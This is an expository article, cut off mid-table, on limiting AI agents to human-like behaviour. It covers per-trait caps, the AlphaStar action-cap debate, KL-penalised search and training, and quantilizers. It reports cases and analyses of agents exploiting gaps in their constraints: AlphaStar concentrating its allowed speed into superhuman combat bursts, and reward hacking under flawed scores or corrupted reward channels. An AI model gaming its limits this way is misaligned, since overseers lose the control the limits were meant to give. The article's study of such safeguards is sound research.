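# Keeping AI agents close to human behaviour: whether a learned human policy limits combinations of abilities

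## Why is an agent held to the best human level on each trait still superhuman?

An artificial agent is a program that observes a situation, takes an action, observes what follows and acts again. Agents play games, drive cars and carry on conversations, and in many games they passed the best people long ago. Developers sometimes want less than superhuman performance, because a program that plays as no person would is hard to learn from and hard to cooperate with. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the conventions of the drivers around it rather than a solution of its own. A contest between a person and a machine is also unfair, and proves little, if the machine wins on reflexes. And people who oversee an agent can anticipate its behaviour more easily if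 it stays within what people do.

Capping each trait at the best human level, the obvious way to hold an agent to human level, does not limit how the traits combine. For example, an agent may be allowed to be as fast as the fastest person and as accurate as the most accurate person. These are usually two different people, so an agent that reaches both caps at once does something nobody can do, without exceeding either cap.

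Decathlon scores show how far the best human level on each trait can exceed what any one person achieves across all of them. The decathlon consists of ten events over two days, with points for each event on a fixed scale. The IAAF (2018), as athletics' world governing body was then called, reported Kevin Mayer's total of 9,126 points, which is still the men's world record. An athlete who equalled the world record in each of the ten events would score 12,687. Specialists who train for one event set those records, so a fairer comparison uses only marks made during decathlons. The best of those marks in each event add up to 10,685, which is 17% more than any decathlete has scored in one competition.

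### How rare a combination is

Suppose that ten traits are statistically independent, so that a person's level on one doesn't help predict their level on the others. A person at the 1-in-100 level on a trait does better than 99% of people, which is good but not extraordinary. The probability of reaching that level on all ten is (1/100)^10, or 1 in 10^20. About 10^11 people have ever lived, so the expected number who reached it on all ten is about one billionth.

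Real traits are seldom independent, and correlation greatly changes how rare a combination is. If the ten traits correlate perfectly, everyone in the top hundredth on one is in the top hundredth on all, so 1 person in 100 has the combination. If traits are negatively correlated, as speed and accuracy often are, the combination is rarer than independence predicts and may not occur at all. For ten normally distributed traits with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the proportion of people in the top hundredth on all ten rises from 1 in 10^20 under independence to roughly 1 in 100,000, which would be tens of thousands of people alive today.

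In *The number of exceptional people* (2025), Gignac worked through a smaller case with three traits (intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability), using correlations from published meta-analyses. He defined "exceptional" as at least two standard deviations above the mean, which about 2.3% of people reach on any one trait. If the traits were independent, about 12 people in a million would be exceptional on all three. Gignac simulated 20 million people, with correlations near zero between intelligence and the other two traits and 0.42 between conscientiousness and emotional stability, and found about 85 in a million. The one moderate correlation therefore raised the count about sevenfold. The effect is smaller at less extreme levels. At one standard deviation, the simulation gave 0.94%, a little over twice the 0.4% expected under independence. These results assume that the traits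 are jointly normal, which is hard to check so far out in the tails.

The figure of 1 in 10^20 is therefore not an estimate for any real set of abilities. But a weaker claim is enough for the argument. Unless the traits are perfectly correlated, fewer people have all of them at a high level than have any one of them. Separate limits on each trait don't account for this difference.

Suppose 10% of people in a population are fast, 10% are accurate and nobody is both. If a designer caps an agent's speed at the level of the fast people and its accuracy at the level of the accurate people, the agent can still be both fast and accurate. Stricter separate limits do not prevent this. Even if the designer requires the agent to match the human rates exactly, being fast in only 10% of its episodes and accurate in only 10%, it can be both in the same 10% and neither in the rest. In one episode in ten,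 it would then show a combination of abilities that nobody in the population has. Preventing this requires a joint limit, which restricts which traits may occur together in one agent.

### AlphaStar and its action caps

Something close to this happened in December 2018, when AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat two professional StarCraft II players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to none each. StarCraft II is a video game in which two players each run an economy and an army in real time. Speed matters a lot, and players measure it in actions per minute. DeepMind had capped AlphaStar's speed. According to Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, the program could take at most 600 actions a minute over 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 and 300 over 60. The system dropped any actions above these limits. DeepMind had consulted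 TLO and the game's maker, Blizzard, about the limits.

In its 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, DeepMind reported that the program averaged 277 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and credited the wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking. Five days later, it clarified that TLO's figure was high because of rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

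Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined recordings of the games and found that AlphaStar was slower than MaNa in their second game by any measure a cap would use. It averaged 180 actions a minute to MaNa's 270, and its rate over its busiest five seconds was 495 to his 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game, while switching between his workers and his main building without giving either new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won the game, and most of its actions there were precisely timed combat orders. Korzekwa also examined 15 recordings of professionals playing each other, who often reached 550 to 600 actions a minute outside combat. In combat their peaks were mostly between 200 and 350, and after excluding repeated keypresses and production orders, Korzekwa could not confidently credit anyone with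 more than about 450. AlphaStar averaged over 400 for five seconds of combat on 14 occasions and over 500 on six, with no wasted clicks.

Professionals are very fast at some moments and very accurate at others. A cap of 600 actions per minute matches their fast moments, but AlphaStar used that speed for accurate actions. Korzekwa thought that speed probably decided the matches, but cautioned that he was not an expert player and had sorted combat from non-combat by eye. AlphaStar could also see the whole map without moving the game's camera, an advantage that counting actions doesn't capture.

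Aleksi Pietikäinen gave a harsher account at the time, in an essay that Boing Boing summarised. He suspected that the program had learned "spam clicking", the habit of making needless clicks, from human recordings. On this account, DeepMind had to loosen the caps to accommodate the habit, and the program then used the slack for superhuman bursts. One reply to *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a LessWrong post about the essay, points out that the objection works only if the useless clicks later turned into useful ones and DeepMind left the caps where they were. The post's figure of more than 1,000 actions a minute over five seconds also fits badly with the cap of 600 and with Korzekwa's counts.

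DeepMind tightened the limits for the version that played anonymously on the public European servers in the summer of 2019. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report a cap of 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, down from 50, and a camera view much like a human player's. The program averaged 200 to 259 actions a minute, depending on which of the game's three races it played, compared with 234 to 317 for people. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun, in *We spoke to Google about their AI*, that its rate never spiked to a level statistically too high for a good player. TLO, by then a co-author, wrote that its control was excellent but did not feel superhuman. The program still placed in the top 0.15% of the region's 90,000 players, though short of the very best, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top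 Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*.

The second set of caps satisfied at least one professional who had lost to the first version, but it did not settle what a fair match would be. Vinyals and colleagues concede that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in real-time matches between people and computers, and they name abilities that the caps did not limit. The program could target places outside its camera view more precisely than a person can, and it could select any set of units anywhere. Each of these abilities could be capped too, but someone would then find another uncapped one. Canaan and colleagues (2019) looked at several such contests and doubted that any game offers a fair comparison. They argued that to be human-level in a meaningful way, a program would have to be human, or very close to it, in its physical, mental and social circumstances.

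### Limiting the whole pattern of behaviour

The alternative is to compare everything the agent does with what people do, rather than comparing it trait by trait. Behaviour that people rarely show then counts against the agent, even if it only combines familiar parts in a new way. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a version of this aim in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, where the goal is to play a video game as well as possible "without doing anything a human wouldn't".

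A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. The agent's policy is π, and the human policy, h, is the true distribution of what the reference people would do, which researchers know only through samples. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one episode, such as one game or one drive. A single click is neither fast nor slow, so speed and accuracy are mostly properties of trajectories.

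Behaviour cloning means training a model to predict recorded human actions from the situations in which people took them. If a designer then keeps an agent close to the resulting model, the model serves as the anchor policy, τ. (Some papers call it the base, reference or blueprint policy.) The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / τ(a) )

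The KL divergence of the agent from the anchor is the log ratio of the agent's probability to the anchor's for each action, averaged according to how often the agent takes that action. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is large if the agent often takes actions that are very unlikely under the anchor, and infinite if the agent takes any action to which the anchor gives zero probability.

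The same formula applies to whole episodes, including those in the fast-and-accurate example. A trained model seldom gives anything a probability of exactly zero, so we assume the anchor gives the impossible combination a probability of one in a thousand. The agent in this example satisfied both separate limits by being fast and accurate in the same tenth of its episodes.

| Behaviour in an episode | People (h) | Anchor (τ) | Agent (π) |
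|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and accurate | 0% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Fast only | 10% | 9.9% | 0% |
| Accurate only | 10% | 9.9% | 0% |
| Neither | 80% | 80.1% | 90% |

The two middle rows add nothing to the divergence, because the agent never behaves in those ways. The other two give 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.801), which is 0.46 + 0.10, or about 0.57 nats. The divergence on speed alone is zero, since agent and anchor are both fast 10% of the time, and it is also zero on accuracy alone, so all of the 0.57 comes from the combination. An agent that was fast and accurate in every episode would have a divergence of ln(1/0.001), or 6.9 nats, compared with 2.3 for one that was always fast and never accurate.

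KL divergence is not symmetric. KL(π‖τ), the direction used here, penalises the agent for taking actions that are unlikely under the anchor. The reverse, KL(τ‖π), penalises it for neglecting actions that are likely under the anchor. In the table, the reverse divergence is infinite because people are sometimes fast but inaccurate and this agent never is.

AlphaStar had an anchor of this kind alongside its caps. Vinyals and colleagues cloned a policy from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then trained the program by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for winning) and added a penalty whenever its action probabilities moved away from the clone's. They added the penalty to encourage exploration and variety, not to limit ability, and it made the program stronger. In a simplified test, agents that only started from the clone reached an internal rating of 1,020,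 while those that also had the penalty reached 1,400.

Staying close to human play may also have partly limited how AlphaStar combined its abilities. Vinyals and colleagues write that the program did not seem to exploit its extra powers of aiming and selection, which they attribute to what it had learned from people. Their evidence is TLO's impression of its play, not a measurement. The penalty did not hold the program at the level of the human clone it was anchored to. The clone alone ranked in the top 16% of players, and the final version ranked in the top 0.15%. The program's play was also recognisably different from that of strong human players, who rely on control groups, the hotkeys for sets of units. Korzekwa reports that it never used them in recordings of games suspected to be AlphaStar's. AlphaStar's action format contained no control groups, so a penalty on its action probabilities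 could not have made it use them.

Later work deliberately uses the anchor to keep agents human-like, in three main ways. A KL penalty, as in AlphaStar, reduces the agent's reward during training by λ times its divergence from the anchor. Regularised search, as in Jacob and colleagues' piKL algorithms, applies the same trade-off while the agent looks ahead to choose its next move. A quantilizer instead ranks the actions in a human-like distribution by a score and samples at random from the top fraction q.

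## How does a KL penalty pull an agent toward human behaviour?

A KL penalty puts a cost on unusual actions, so the agent takes them only where they earn more than they cost. Consider a single decision, and let Q(a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now. The agent's policy π is the one that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(π‖τ)

The first term is the expected value. The second is the weight λ times the agent's divergence from the anchor policy τ. At λ = 0.1, each nat of divergence lowers the objective by as much as losing 0.1 units of reward.

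### The best policy for a given λ

This problem has an exact solution. The probabilities must sum to one, so we add a Lagrange multiplier μ for that constraint, differentiate with respect to π(a) and set the result to zero:

Q(a) − λ ln( π(a) / τ(a) ) − λ − μ = 0

Solving for π(a) gives

π\*(a) = τ(a) exp( Q(a)/λ ) / Z

where Z is the sum of τ(b) exp(Q(b)/λ) over all actions b. To check that this is the maximum, rearrange the formula to express Q(a) in terms of π\*(a) and substitute it into the objective. For any policy π, the objective then equals λ ln Z − λ KL(π‖π\*). This is highest when π = π\*, so every other policy does worse.

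The agent starts from the anchor's probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value. Suppose the anchor takes a usual action 70% of the time, a less usual one 29% and a rare one 1%, with values of 0, 0.2 and 1.0 respectively.

| | Anchor | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual action (value 0) | 70% | 58% | 24% | 0.3% |
| Less usual action (value 0.2) | 29% | 36% | 27% | 1% |
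| Rare action (value 1.0) | 1% | 6% | 50% | 99% |
| Expected value | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| KL(π‖τ), in nats | 0 | 0.08 | 1.67 | 4.48 |

At λ = 0.5 the agent still behaves much like the anchor, but at λ = 0.1 it takes the rare action almost every time. The change is abrupt because λ sits inside an exponential. Raising an action's value by λ multiplies its odds relative to any alternative by e (about 2.7). The rare action starts at odds of 1 to 70 relative to the usual one, and ln 70 is 4.25, so the two become equally likely when the rare action's value advantage of 1.0 equals 4.25λ, at λ = 0.235.

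The penalty therefore only weakly discourages an action that is rare in human behaviour but valuable. If the anchor takes an action ten times less often, the advantage needed to keep it equally likely under the agent's policy rises by only 2.3λ. An action that the anchor takes once in a million decisions needs an advantage of 13.8λ to become as likely as one the anchor takes almost always. At λ = 0.1, that is about 1.4 units of reward. This matters for superhuman combinations of abilities, which are likely to be very rare in human behaviour and very rewarding. Only an action with an anchor probability of exactly zero is ruled out at every λ.

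How strongly λ constrains the agent also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, so the same λ can keep an agent close to the human policy in one game and allow large departures in another.

### piKL-hedge

The formula assumes that each action has a known value. In Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and reveal them together, the value of an action depends on what the other six do at the same moment. Jacob and colleagues designed piKL-hedge for such games. It adds an anchor to hedge, an older algorithm that adjusts each player's policy over many rounds of simulated play. Each player i has a composite utility:

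U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ_i KL(π_i‖τ_i)

Here u_i is the player's expected reward, which depends on the policies of all the others, π_−i. On each turn of a real game, the program works through these steps:

1. For each of the seven players, it draws up to 30 of the likeliest actions from a policy cloned from human games. An action is a full set of orders for the player's units.
2. It computes a policy for each player over that player's candidate actions, using the update rule below.
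3. It samples one action for each player from these policies.
4. For every candidate action a, it updates Q(a), the average reward that a would have earned against the actions sampled for the other players so far. The rewards come from a second network, which estimates how well each player stands after a given set of orders.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for many rounds, and then averages each player's policies over all the rounds. The agent plays from its own average.

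The update rule is simplest in the notation of Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy*. In round t, each player's policy is proportional to

exp( ( Q(a) + λ ln τ(a) ) / ( κ + λ ) )

where κ is a temperature that shrinks as the rounds go on. Early on, κ flattens the policy, so the program tries a wide range of actions. Once κ is negligible, the expression becomes τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), the same solution as before, except that Q now reflects opponents who are adjusting too. With λ = 0, the rule reduces to ordinary hedge.

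Jacob and colleagues prove that the average policy stays within a certain distance of the anchor. After T rounds,

KL(π‖τ) ≤ (1/λ) ( R/T + D )

D is the range of possible rewards, and R is the player's regret, which is how much more composite utility the best fixed policy would have earned against the same opposing actions. The bound holds because the anchor is one of those fixed policies. It incurs no penalty and earns at most D less reward per round than the player did. If the player's average penalty exceeded D by more than R/T, playing the anchor in every round would have earned over R more composite utility, which contradicts the definition of R. Because KL divergence is convex, the averaged policy is no further from the anchor than the individual rounds' policies are on average. R grows only logarithmically with T, so R/T approaches zero as T increases and the bound approaches D/λ.

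This bound applies to one decision. The program runs piKL-hedge again on every turn, and the policy can diverge by up to D/λ each time, so the theorem sets no fixed limit on the divergence over a whole game.

The bound is also loose. In the three-action example, the rewards have a range of 1, so the bound is 2, 5 and 10 nats at the three values of λ, while the actual divergences are 0.08, 1.67 and 4.48 nats. An agent that always took the rare action would have a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which is within the bound at λ = 0.2.

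A second theorem concerns playing strength and applies only to two-player games in which the players' interests are directly opposed. The players' average policies approach a state in which neither could gain more than λβ by switching to another policy, where β is ln(1/τ) and τ is the probability the anchor gives its least likely action. (If the players have different values of λ or different anchors, the limit is the larger of their two λβ products.) With the example's anchor and λ = 0.1, a player could gain at most 0.46 units of reward by switching. Raising λ weakens this guarantee, although it tightens the guarantee from the first theorem.

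Bakhtin and colleagues changed the algorithm for their Diplomacy agent, Diplodocus, so that each simulated player draws a new λ in each round instead of using one fixed value. On most turns, the draws range from 0.0001 to 0.1. They represent a population in which some players stick closely to human habits and others mostly play to win. Diplodocus itself then plays with λ = 0.0001, except on the first turn, where it uses 0.01.

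Scores in the game run from 0 to 1, so at λ = 0.0001 the bound is 10,000 nats, which is no restriction. Much of the human influence on the agent's own move must therefore come from modelling opponents as human-like and from the list of candidate actions. In Jacob and colleagues' agent, a network trained only on human games supplies that list, and the agent can't choose an action that isn't on it, however good. In Diplodocus, the list comes from a network that has also learned from self-play, in which the program plays against copies of itself.

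### Tree search with a human prior

Programs for chess and Go usually choose moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations from the current position. At each step of a simulation, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, picks the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c τ(a) √N / ( 1 + n(a) )

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that tried move a, n(a) is the number of those simulations, N is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. τ(a) is the prior, the probability that a network gives the move before any search. The second term is a bonus for moves that the prior favours and the search has rarely tried. After the last simulation, the program's policy gives each move a probability equal to its share of the simulations. AlphaZero learned its prior from self-play, but Jacob and colleagues used a policy cloned from human games.

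AlphaZero's designers chose this rule by hand, without a KL penalty in mind. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, proved that the visit shares nevertheless approximate the policy that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(τ‖π), with λ = c √N / ( |A| + N )

where |A| is the number of available moves. The reason is visible in a short derivation by Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*. Apart from the 1 in the denominator, a move's score equals the rate at which this objective rises as the move's share of visits rises. A search that always visits the highest-scoring move therefore climbs toward the maximum. At the maximum all the scores equal some common number u, which gives

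π(a) = λ τ(a) / ( u − Q(a) )

The penalty weakens as the search gets longer. With 30 legal moves and c = 2, λ is about 0.18 after 50 simulations, the number Jacob and colleagues used in their main chess and Go tests, and about 0.03 after 5,000. Lengthening the search without changing c therefore lets the program move further from human play.

A short search also restrains the agent in a way the formula leaves out. The program learns a move's value only by trying it. At c = 2 and 50 simulations, an untried move with a prior of 0.001 gets a bonus of only 0.014, so the search may never try it. In that case the agent avoids the move because it never learns the move's value, and a longer search may remove this restraint as well.

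### The penalty as a training loss

An agent that acts straight from a trained network does no search at the moment of decision, so training has to build the penalty into the network. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, did this for simulated drivers. The agents drive under their current policy. For each observation, the policy network and a frozen anchor both give probabilities to 651 combinations of acceleration and steering, and the program computes the divergence between the two. It adds this divergence to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

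loss = (1 − λ) × PPO loss + λ KL(τ‖π)

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely, in small steps, if they turned out better than expected. λ here divides a fixed total between two losses, so its values are not comparable with those in the formulas above. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the full PPO loss and adds λ times the divergence.

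Both methods compute the penalty on situations the agent reaches, whereas behaviour cloning trains only on situations in the human recordings. If the agent gets closer to the car ahead than any recorded driver did, the penalty still pulls it toward what the anchor predicts there, even if that prediction is bad.

Designers can also subtract the penalty from the reward, which has a different effect. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, work out the difference for language models, whose actions are tokens (words or parts of words). If the penalty is part of the reward for a whole answer, training penalises each token for its own divergence and for all later divergence in the answer. If the penalty is a separate loss at each token, training penalises each token only for its own divergence. The driving methods use a separate loss, so the penalty does not discourage a manoeuvre merely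 because it leads to situations where the agent will later depart from the anchor.

Zhang and Ba recommend the separate loss for training on reasoning problems, where answers are long and rewards are reliable. But they note that only the reward version follows the true gradient of the divergence over the whole sequence. This is an advantage if the aim is to limit whole patterns of behaviour.

Bakhtin and colleagues instead run regularised search on every turn of self-play and train the network to predict the policies that the search produces.

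### The two directions

piKL-hedge penalises KL(π‖τ), while tree search and the driving methods penalise KL(τ‖π). Machine learning papers usually call the first "reverse KL" and the second "forward KL". The choice matters a great deal if the purpose is to stop an agent from doing what no person does.

Suppose an agent π spends 30% of its choices on actions that no human takes and copies people exactly in the other 70%, and the anchor τ is a perfect copy of the human policy. KL(τ‖π) averages over what people do. The agent takes each human action 0.7 times as often as people do, so the divergence is ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, and the non-human actions don't enter the sum. KL(π‖τ) averages over what the agent does, so it is infinite, because the anchor gives zero probability to actions the agent takes. Even if the anchor gave those actions a combined probability of one in a million, KL(π‖τ) would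 still be 3.5 nats, about ten times KL(τ‖π).

KL(τ‖π) therefore penalises the agent for making human actions less likely, regardless of what it does instead. Suppose an action that no person ever takes is worth Δ more than every human alternative. Under KL(τ‖π), the best policy takes that action in a fraction 1 − λ/Δ of choices whenever Δ exceeds λ, so an advantage of 2λ is enough for half of all choices. Under KL(π‖τ), an action with a small anchor probability τ needs an advantage of about λ ln(1/τ) to reach half, which grows without limit as τ approaches zero.

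In the earlier example, the rare action has these probabilities:

| | KL(π‖τ) | KL(τ‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 6% | 47% |
| λ = 0.2 | 50% | 79% |
| λ = 0.1 | 99% | 89% |

Penalising the other direction, KL(τ‖π), lets the 1% action take up nearly half of all choices at λ = 0.5, a value that kept the agent close to the anchor under KL(π‖τ). Zhang and Ba show that penalising KL(τ‖π) is equivalent to penalising KL(π‖τ) with a transformed reward that exaggerates differences among the highest values. At λ = 0.1, KL(τ‖π) keeps the agent closer to the anchor than KL(π‖τ) does, because it heavily penalises abandoning common actions altogether. Those actions still keep little of their probability. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that all the actions other than the best one have a combined probability of at most λ(1 − τ)/Δ, where τ is the best action's anchor probability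 and Δ is its lead over the runner-up. In the example at λ = 0.1, this limit is 12%.

Experiments comparing the two directions don't settle which is better for keeping an agent close to human behaviour. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports much better results with KL(τ‖π), which it describes as a softer constraint that leaves the model free to explore. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results with KL(π‖τ). Both papers trained language models to solve problems, and neither tested whether a model stayed within human behaviour. Jacob and colleagues mention in a footnote that the exact form of the penalty did not seem critical in their games, and that they chose KL(π‖τ) because it simplified the analysis and programming. But they measured playing strength and how often the agent predicted human moves, and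 an agent can do well on both while still sometimes acting as no person would.

| Method | Where the penalty acts | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| piKL-hedge (Diplomacy) | Search on each turn | KL(π‖τ) |
| Diplodocus (Diplomacy) | Search, in training and in play | KL(π‖τ) |
| Tree search with a human prior (chess, Go) | Each position in the search tree | KL(τ‖π), approximately |
| Cornelisse and Vinitsky; Cornelisse and colleagues (driving) | Training loss on visited situations | KL(τ‖π) |
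| Standard objective for language models | Reward or training loss | KL(π‖τ) |

For language models, the anchor is usually the model before reinforcement learning. The standard objective penalises KL(π‖τ), but the training code does not always follow it. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training reasoning models, estimates the penalty from sampled tokens. Zhang and Ba explain that this estimate has the correct average value for KL(π‖τ), but training follows the gradient of KL(τ‖π). This gives the model weaker protection against actions that the anchor almost never takes than the stated objective would.

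## How does a quantilizer choose among human actions?

A quantilizer samples from the top-scoring fraction q of human actions, in proportion to how often people choose each one. However high an action scores, it never becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is among people. Under a KL penalty, by contrast, an agent will take a very rare human action almost every time if the action is valuable enough.

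Jessica Taylor proposed the design while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. Taylor was worried about goals that leave something out. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work, gives the example of a program that trades stocks for profit and whose goal does not account for market crashes. Human traders seldom cause crashes, so a program that mostly trades as they do should seldom cause them either.

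In the previous section's example, people choose three actions 70%, 29% and 1% of the time, and the actions are worth 0, 0.2 and 1.0 respectively. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 starts from the best action and works down until the human probabilities add up to 10%. The best action contributes 1 percentage point, and the second-best contributes 9 of its 29. Dividing both by 0.1 makes them sum to one, so the quantilizer chooses the best action 10% of the time and the second-best 90% of the time.

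| | People (q = 1) | q = 0.3 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual action (value 0) | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Less usual action (value 0.2) | 29% | 97% | 90% | 0% |
| Rare action (value 1.0) | 1% | 3% | 10% | 100% |
| Expected value | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

At q = 1 the agent copies people. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to things people sometimes do. A quantilizer's choice depends only on the order of the scores. If the rare action were worth 10 instead of 1, an agent with a KL penalty at λ = 0.5 would go from taking it 6% of the time to almost always, while the 0.1-quantilizer would still take it 10% of the time.

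The same arithmetic applies to whole episodes. In the fast-and-accurate example, the impossible combination had a probability of one in a thousand under the anchor. A 0.1-quantilizer that samples episodes from that anchor would produce the combination in at most 1% of them, even if those episodes scored highest.

### The guarantee and what it assumes

Let τ be the base distribution, the one the quantilizer samples from. An action well inside the top fraction has probability τ(a)/q, an action on the boundary has less, and an action below it has none. So for every action

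π(a) ≤ τ(a)/q

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ τ(a) c(a)

The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The designer does not have to know what the cost is or which actions incur it. But the bound applies to an average, so a single decision can still turn out very badly.

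Taylor also proved that quantilizing gives the highest expected score of any strategy for which the factor of 1/q holds for every possible cost. A cost could fall entirely on any single action, so no action a may have a probability above τ(a)/q. A quantilizer maximises the expected score under these limits by giving the highest-scoring action its maximum probability, then the next highest, until the probabilities sum to one.

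Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restated this as a guarantee about true performance. An action's true value is its score minus a hidden cost, and the designer knows only that this cost is never negative and averages at most k when people act. A quantilizer's true performance is then at least its expected score minus k/q, and no other strategy has a better guarantee than the best quantilizer.

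The best q depends on k. If k is 0.02 in the three-action example, copying people guarantees 0.05 units of value, q = 0.3 guarantees 0.16, q = 0.1 guarantees 0.08 and q = 0.01 guarantees −1. If k is below 0.008, the designer should always take the rare action. If k is above 0.068, which is the expected value of human behaviour, copying people is best.

The result depends heavily on the hidden part being a cost. Carey shows that a weaker version holds if there are also hidden benefits up to some known limit. If hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. People's hidden harms may then be enormous but offset on average by equally large benefits, and an agent that changes the proportions can keep the harms and lose the benefits. If harms are limited and benefits are not, either imitation or maximisation gives the best guarantee, never a quantilizer in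 between.

An action that people never take has no bound. Carey points out that this affects many methods that mix imitation with optimisation. In a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles, each exact action has a base probability of zero, so an agent that picks the single best action has no guarantee, even if its objective rewards human-like behaviour.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method with nearly the same effect. The program draws n actions from the base distribution and takes the one with the highest score. With n = 10 in the example, the rare action is chosen if it appears in at least one of the ten draws, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. The probability is 87.6% for the less usual action and 2.8% for the usual one, compared with 90% and 0% under the 0.1-quantilizer.

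Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each action as F^n − G^n. F is the chance that one draw scores no higher than the action, and G is the chance that it scores lower. If no two actions tie, F − G is τ(a). Factoring gives

F^n − G^n = τ(a) ( F^(n−1) + F^(n−2) G + … + G^(n−1) )

The second bracket has n terms, none greater than 1, so the action is at most n times as likely as it is under the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit, and the bound on expected cost follows in the same way.

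A quantilizer set to the top tenth of actions samples evenly from only that tenth. Best-of-10 returns an action from below the top tenth 35% of the time, because all ten draws can miss it, and otherwise favours the highest-scoring actions.

Best-of-n also stays a little closer to the base distribution. Its KL divergence is at most ln n − (n−1)/n, which is 1.40 nats for n = 10, while a 0.1-quantilizer can reach ln 10, or 2.30. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many earlier papers treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound, and sometimes a very loose one. For example, if the base distribution is a fair coin and heads scores higher, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.91 for n = 1,000.

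### Whole plans and single steps

The limit of 1/q applies to each thing the agent samples, whether a whole plan or a single action. If the agent samples a complete 20-step plan from the top tenth of human plans, no plan becomes more than 10 times as likely as it is among people. If it instead samples from the top tenth of actions at each step, every step may contribute a factor of 10, so a plan can become 10^20 times as likely.

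Suppose a person has a 1 in 10 chance of making a move in the top tenth at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of making 20 such moves in a row is 1 in 10^20, the same as the chance of reaching the 1-in-100 level on ten independent traits. An agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer at each step makes 20 such moves in a row in every episode, although no single move is unusual for a person. A 0.1-quantilizer applied to whole plans would do so at most once in 10^19 episodes on average.

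Like separate limits on each trait, quantilizing step by step lets through combinations of abilities that few people have. Suppose an agent first chooses how fast to act and then how precisely to aim. Suppose also that people's speed and precision are independent, and that the score is the sum of the two percentiles, each from 0 to 1. One person in 64 is in the top eighth on both. An agent that quantilizes each choice with q = 1/8 is in the top eighth on both every time. An agent that quantilizes the pair with q = 1/8 samples from all pairs whose percentiles sum to at least 1.5, including very fast but moderately precise ones, so it is in the top eighth on both only one time in eight.

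A designer could use a larger q at each step. To keep the ratio over 20 steps at or below 10, each step needs a q of about 0.89, so the agent discards only the worst 11% of actions each time. Quantilizing each step with a small q is safe only if the total harm is the sum of separate harms from each step and the steps don't affect each other. The expected total harm is then at most 1/q times the human level. A harm that arises from the combination of actions, such as an unfair advantage in a game, breaks this condition.

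Quantilizing a whole plan is harder in practice, because the agent has to score complete plans before acting and events may not follow the plan. The agent can instead choose among whole policies. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied an agent that explores every state, picks one at random from those where it observed a high reward, then goes there and stays. If only a small fraction of states report falsely high rewards, the agent loses little on average. In one of their examples, a household robot measures an inflated reward in the shower. A maximiser would stay there, whereas their agent would probably pick somewhere else. This agent chooses only once, so its risk does not build up over time. Most agents are used many times, and MIRI notes that Taylor's paper shows ordinary quantilizers behaving poorly in repeated games.

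### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a flawed score in place of the true objective:

| Environment | True objective | Score given to the agent | Human episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (a car in a valley) | Reach the finish line quickly | How far right the car is | 901 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | Stay up and move forward | How far the robot leans forward | 3,835 |
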